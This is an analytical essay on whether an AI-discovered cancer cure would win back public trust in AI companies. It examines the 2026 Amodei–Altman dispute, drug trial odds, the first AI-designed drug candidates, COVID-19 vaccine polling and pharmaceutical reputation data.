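About three weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about what would make people trust AI. Amodei thought a real cure for cancer would do it. Altman thought people cared more about keeping control of their own future. Regulators had not yet approved any drug discovered by AI, so neither man could point to a case. But evidence from the COVID-19 vaccines and from AI-designed drugs now in trials can test some of the assumptions behind Amodei's claim.

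### The August 2026 dispute

The argument started on the podcast "All In", where the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was worsening the public's view of AI, which was increasing opposition to data centres, and called on him to present a more positive image. David Sacks, a co-host and formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that only it could easily follow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

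Amodei answered on X on 15 August. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Amodei agreed that the public had a negative view of AI but called this "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people had distrusted companies, governments and the tech industry for decades. He thought that saying AI would cure cancer had become a cliché and that most people found it deceptive. He wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". In his view, the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

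Amodei also supported a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he saw "early glimmers" of results in biology. He said that until there were real accomplishments, he would avoid empty promises and be honest about the risks.

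On David Senra's podcast, released on 23 August, Altman criticised people in AI who offer the world cures and cheap goods in exchange for its autonomy, though he did not name Amodei. He called this "a terrible sales pitch" and imitated a ruler giving gifts to "dear peasants". The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman* points out that Altman had suggested a year earlier that enough computing power might cure cancer.

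Amodei says most people think the promise of a cure is deceptive, but Altman has said people believe it and like the idea. He said the industry has failed to explain how people will stay in control and have meaningful lives. Surveys support Altman more than Amodei, since most Americans expect AI to help medical research. But people can expect that and still think a chief executive who promises to cure cancer is misleading them, and no pollster seems to have asked about this.

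Altman repeated his point in October. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's agency, but not a serious loss of control to AI. He also rejected the idea that one laboratory should hold the technology and share out the gains. Amodei had not proposed that, and his August post said that regulation should constrain the most powerful companies and leave room for models that anyone can download. Both men's companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so each man had a financial interest in how people saw him.

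### Whether the companies' warnings are to blame

Like Baker, Maney (2026) blamed the industry's own words. In March, he argued in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and the other AI kingpins* that executives had overhyped AI while frightening people about their jobs. He thinks a new technology catches on when it works reliably and people understand why they need it. A better search tool meets both conditions, but the prediction that AI agents will soon do half of someone's work, or leave them unemployed, is too much for people to accept at once. He recommends releasing useful products at a pace people can follow.

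Warnings about safety could also do harm by reminding people of danger. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) compares AI companies with airlines, which learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it made passengers think of crashes. By the 1930s, their advertisements also avoided pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance work. Pan Am broke this rule in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats, and in December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. Gioino thinks Anthropic makes the same mistake, for example in a television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted.

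Lockerbie only weakly supports this theory, because a bombing would have damaged Pan Am whatever it had advertised. Airlines could also stay quiet about safety because independent investigators examined every crash and published their findings, and AI has no equivalent. If AI companies stopped talking about the risks, people would still hear about them from former employees and reports of break-ins, and might conclude that the companies had been hiding something. That kind of news was among the most damaging in Slovic's nuclear experiment.

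The polls don't suggest that warnings are the main cause of the public mood either. Pew's measure of concern rose sharply in 2023, when the first widely reported warnings appeared, but ChatGPT was spreading at the same time. Concern then stayed level for three years while the warnings intensified. Opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water and noise, which have little to do with Amodei's warnings about extinction.

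Warnings about jobs may have had more influence. Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, though Ma notes that he has since softened this prediction. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs has kept rising. Executives' predictions may have contributed, along with layoffs, news coverage and people's own experience of what AI can do at work, but no survey separates these causes.

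### The argument in five premises

Amodei's claim was one sentence in a long post, and he did not set out the reasoning behind it. For a cure to win back public trust in the way he describes, five things would need to be true, or nearly true:

1. People distrust AI companies largely because the promised benefits have not arrived.
2. A cure would reach the public as a single, visible event.
3. People would credit AI for the cure, and not only doctors or drug companies.
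4. The credit would spread to AI in general and to the companies that make it.
5. The credit would outweigh fears about jobs, power and safety.

Trust in AI could also grow through a steady run of new treatments rather than a single event, as trust in IVF did over several decades. The argument that cures will win the public over would be weakened more if people didn't credit AI for them.

### Undelivered benefits as a cause of distrust

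Amodei's post attributes distrust both to AI companies' broken promises and to decades of suspicion towards companies and governments. These explanations don't fit together easily, because suspicion that old would predate any failure by AI companies to deliver. A cure would answer the complaint about broken promises but leave the older suspicion in place.

People who already benefit from AI offer a partial test of whether benefits improve opinion. If missing benefits were the main problem, frequent users should view AI favourably. In Annenberg's survey, frequent users were more hopeful than other people, but more of them still expected AI to harm the country than to help it. The comparison probably overstates how much using AI improves people's opinion of it, because people who like AI are more likely to use it often. Gioino also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of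 Americans trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, even as use kept rising.

Many people also want AI companies to be legally liable for harm and to meet independent safety standards, and curing a disease would not satisfy either demand.

But Amodei is probably right about some of the public. Many Americans have told pollsters that they don't know enough to say whether AI's leaders represent their interests. A treatment that saved a relative's life could well impress someone without a firm view of AI companies.

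### Why a cure may not arrive on one day

A new drug must go through three phases of human trials before the FDA decides whether to approve it. The table gives the FDA's general guide to each phase, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Phase | Participants | What researchers want to know | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people | Whether the drug is safe, and at what dose | Several months | About 70% |
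| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether it seems to work, and its side effects | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it works better than the alternative and is safe in a large group | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplied together, the three success rates give only a 6% or 7% chance that a drug entering Phase 1 passes all the trials. At 6%, a company would need about 11 drugs with independent chances of success for an even chance that at least one passed. AI might improve these odds by choosing better drugs, but the public would still hear about many early results that came to nothing.

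Cancer is also many diseases. Even in the same organ, tumours grow because of different genetic faults, so a drug that works against one fault may do nothing for a patient with another. Imatinib, which the FDA approved in 2001, came close to most people's idea of a cancer cure. It blocks the abnormal protein that drives chronic myeloid leukaemia, and it turned a usually fatal disease into one that most patients can live with for decades. Time magazine put the drug on its cover. But that leukaemia accounts for only about one in 200 new cancer cases in the United States, and most other cancers do not depend so completely on a single protein.

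The Salk vaccine was an exception because a single product prevented a dreaded disease and a single trial showed that it worked. Cancer treatment is more likely to improve through a series of drugs, each of which helps some patients with some tumours. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a company that develops cancer treatments, thinks AI could realistically help turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, like HIV. That would be an enormous achievement, but it might happen without any single announcement.

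### How far AI-designed drugs have got

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest was zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on a placebo. The FDA expects to decide on it in the first quarter of 2027.

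Even if the FDA approves zasocitinib, people may disagree about whether AI discovered it. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nimbus's head of research said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". An earlier drug, Sotyktu, blocks the same protein and won approval for psoriasis in 2022, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*. *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* (Chu, 2026) reports that zasocitinib beat Sotyktu in a direct comparison, so patients may well benefit.

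AI deserves more credit for rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used generative AI to find the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a small, short trial of 71 patients over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in those on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on a placebo. A Phase 3 trial of about 320 patients in China began in September 2026, with its main results expected around October 2029.

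The company Generate Biomedicines has also reached Phase 3, with an antibody for severe asthma that it says it "optimized using AI". It expects results in late 2028 or early 2029. None of these three drugs treats cancer. Other AI candidates have failed, including one that developers dropped in Phase 1.

An approval alone would not attract much attention. The FDA had approved 46 new drugs in 2026 by 9 October, according to its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). The latest was for herpes lesions in people with weakened immune systems. The first drug that could credibly be credited to AI would get more publicity than most, but it would still be one of dozens approved that year.

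### The promises of November 2026

In early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted "real significant strides" in biology, health and the curing of diseases over the next 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026). He acknowledged that cures had become "a trope in this field", much as Amodei had called them a cliché. His deadline falls between November 2027 and May 2028, before the main results for rentosertib or the asthma antibody are due. Because he predicted strides rather than a finished cure, a laboratory discovery or an encouraging early trial could fulfil the prediction without most people noticing any difference.

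Amodei went further less than three months after criticising empty promises. In a video for investors, which Anthropic released on 10 November as it began marketing its shares, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". The founders' letter to investors was more cautious, saying that AI would speed up medicine and was "potentially" able to cure such diseases (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*).

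The date matches the earliest timetable in Amodei's 2024 essay. But EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that the essay made the date conditional on powerful AI and set different goals for each disease. The sentence that spread from the video left out these qualifications.

Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist who is very optimistic about what AI can do for health, both said that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects replies from Topol and others. Dave Ricks, the CEO of the drug company Eli Lilly, thought the outcome Amodei described would be amazing but unlikely. He said that the map of biology was "still largely a blank page" and that proving a drug works in people takes the most time. Rich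 Law, another critic, wrote that data exists for less than 1% of biology and that a drug needs five to eight years in the clinic.

By Law's estimate, a drug would have to enter trials by about late 2028 if testing took eight years, or about late 2031 if it took five, to reach patients before November 2036. That leaves two to five years to discover treatments for dozens of cancers and three other groups of diseases. A few drugs could meet the deadline, particularly if, as Amodei has argued, their effects were large enough for shorter trials to detect. But making all four groups of diseases relics of the past would require nearly all of the necessary drugs to succeed and then reach patients everywhere.

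According to Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, was less careful in his criticism and called such projections "complete BS". He said his company had evaluated about 50 AI firms, none of which had independently produced a viable drug. This is evidence about what those firms had managed so far, but it doesn't settle what much more capable systems could do. Any drugs those systems produced would still have to pass the same trials.

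No poll shows what the public made of the video. On social media, many people compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos falsely claimed that it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. People who post angry replies are not a representative sample. The comparison is also unfair in one respect, because Holmes lied about what her machines could already do, while Amodei was making a forecast. But the reaction fits his warning in August that people hear such claims as deceptive. Making the claim in an advertisement for shares gave them another reason to doubt it. Anthropic seemed aware of public hostility to AI, since its prospectus was expected to warn investors about it, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*.

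### Who would get the credit

Patients usually get a new drug through a doctor, and the packet carries a drug company's name. A company that makes a general-purpose model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, would be several steps further removed from the patient. According to Constantin, the founders' letter says that Anthropic's work with drug companies can cut the time to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". If this helped a cancer drug reach patients sooner, few of them would know that Anthropic had been involved.

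People don't always know who was behind a famous success. Months after the Salk vaccine was announced, almost a third of Americans could not say who had done most to develop it. Isomorphic Labs may be more likely to be recognized because it designs drugs itself, but many people would need reminding that it belongs to Google's parent company.

Journalists and AI companies could also give AI too much credit, as some did in the story of the dog with cancer. An AI company that had contributed to a real cure would say so, and journalists would be eager to report it. The 1998 front-page story about endostatin suggests that prominent coverage can raise hopes even without new evidence. But the company would be praising itself to a public that mostly distrusts it, and the doctors and drug makers involved might describe its contribution more modestly.

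### The COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the closest recent case to the event Amodei has in mind. In November 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, Pfizer and Moderna announced that their vaccines were more than 90% effective. Both used messenger RNA (mRNA), which no approved vaccine had used before. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that vaccination had prevented at least 14 million deaths worldwide in its first year.

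Pew Research Center repeatedly asked Americans whether they would get a vaccine. The table shows the shares who said they definitely or probably would. The February 2021 figures include people who had already had a dose.

| Pew survey | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 72% | 79% | 65% | 14 points |
| September 2020 | 51% | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| November 2020 | 60% | 69% | 50% | 19 points |
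| February 2021 | 69% | 83% | 56% | 27 points |

The November survey began two days after Moderna's announcement and nine days after Pfizer's. Willingness had risen nine points since September, so the good results probably persuaded people. But Joe Biden had also won the presidential election that month, which may explain why willingness rose more among Democrats. By February, more people in both parties wanted the vaccine than in September, but the gap between the parties had almost doubled. In September 2021, Gallup found that 92% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans had received at least one dose, even though the programme that paid for much of the vaccines' development had started under a Republican president.

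The drug industry's reputation improved for a while during the pandemic. In Harris polls, the share of Americans with a positive view of it rose from 32% in January 2020 to 62% in February 2021, when the first vaccinations were under way. Gallup, which asks people to rate the industry from very positive to very negative, recorded a smaller rise, from 27% positive in 2019 to 34% in August 2020, before anyone knew that the vaccines worked. By 2023, Gallup's figure had fallen to 18%, nine points below its 2019 level.

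The two pollsters asked different questions, so the peak of 62% and the low of 18% shouldn't be treated as a single trend. Other causes, such as drug prices and lawsuits over opioid painkillers, may explain some of the fall. Still, Gallup's figures make it hard to argue that the vaccines gave the companies any lasting goodwill.

Public confidence in medical scientists did not rise either. Pew found that 43% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in them in April 2020, 40% in November, just after the vaccine results, and 29% in December 2021, when most adults had been vaccinated. The vaccines' success was not enough to prevent this decline, but it probably did not cause it. People had spent that year arguing about vaccine mandates and masks, and new variants had infected many who were vaccinated.

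Doubts spread to older vaccines too. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who thought it extremely important for parents to have their children vaccinated halved from 52% in 2019 to 26% in 2024, while among Democrats it fell from 67% to 63%. Government support for the new technology was not secure either. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, less than two years after the scientists whose work made the COVID-19 vaccines possible won a Nobel Prize.

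The comparison with the vaccine may be too pessimistic for a cancer cure. Governments and employers pressed healthy people to accept the vaccine, and some of them had side effects and could not see what it had prevented. Cancer patients would ask for the cure, and their families would see them recover. Nobody would lose a job for refusing it, so a dispute like the one over mandates is much less likely.

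The vaccines had an advantage in another respect, because Americans got them free. New cancer drugs are often very expensive, and a high price can make even the manufacturer of a cure unpopular. In 2013, the drug company Gilead began selling Sovaldi, a pill that cured most patients with hepatitis C when taken with other drugs. Gilead charged $84,000 for a 12-week course, and much of the public discussion was about the price. In 2015, two senators who had investigated concluded that Gilead had set the price to maximise revenue, with little regard for how many patients could get the drug.

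After Amodei's post, an OpenAI employee argued that the drug industry constantly delivers advances but remains among the least trusted industries. She wrote that people would also judge AI companies on pricing, access, lobbying, openness and who ends up with power, according to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. The COVID-19 and hepatitis C cases support her argument. They suggest that medical success can make people want a product, and think better of its makers for a time, without giving them lasting trust in the industry.

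### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

AI companies had already produced results in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open question in mathematics, followed in November. On 2 December, Anthropic published a paper signed by its model Claude that settled another problem that had been open for decades.

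These results avoid two of the difficulties with a cure, because each had a clear date and no doctors or drug companies shared the credit. If an impressive achievement could improve opinion of AI by itself, these might have done so that autumn. But there seems to be no published poll that asked the public about the proofs, or that repeated a general question about AI shortly before and after them.

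The nearest poll, which Ipsos began three days after OpenAI's October release, was very negative, but it had no earlier result for comparison and finished before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved. Four weeks after the release, voters rejected data centres in nearly all the local ballot measures on the subject. These votes rule out enthusiasm strong enough to make towns welcome data centres, but they don't measure what people thought about AI.

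The proofs probably had little, if any, effect on general opinion, since few people can follow them and they improved nobody's health or income. A cure would mean far more to the public, so even a poll showing that the proofs had not changed opinion would be only weak evidence against Amodei.

### Jobs, power and safety

A cure would also have to outweigh fears that it did nothing to reduce. Many Americans are already hopeful about AI in medicine but still expect AI to harm the country. They would have less reason to be surprised by a cure than people who thought the promise of one was a lie. Their objections concern work, privacy and who is in charge. An office worker whose job disappeared could be grateful for a cancer drug without forgiving the company that helped make it.

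A cure could make some of these fears worse. If an AI system can solve problems that generations of scientists couldn't, it can presumably do many other people's jobs. The company that owned it would also become richer and more influential, as Altman's imaginary peasants had to accept. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Amodei that the only way forward was AI that is "widely available, shared, and open". A cure from a model that one company controlled would strengthen the objection for people who share that worry about power.

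Even someone with a strong personal reason to want a cure may want AI development to slow down. The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* is by an AI professor who carries a mutation that greatly increases the risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Amodei was the author's mentor 15 years ago, when both wanted to use AI to detect cancer. The author knows far more about AI than most patients do, so the essay doesn't show how common this view is.

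By November, Amodei was telling investors that the company that "gets the risks right" would have "the license to operate that society trusts", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). This is more demanding than his August claim, because a company would have to avoid serious accidents as well as deliver benefits. If bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it, one more break-in could undo much of the trust gained from a cure.

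In Gallup's 2026 poll, 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, 9% thought it did more good, and 52% said it did equal amounts of both. For optimists to equal pessimists, well over half of the middle group (30 of the 52 points) would have to become positive, or almost two in five pessimists would have to become optimists. The drug industry's positive rating in the Harris poll did rise by 30 points during the pandemic, but that took a disease that had disrupted everyone's life and a free vaccine that almost every adult could get within months.
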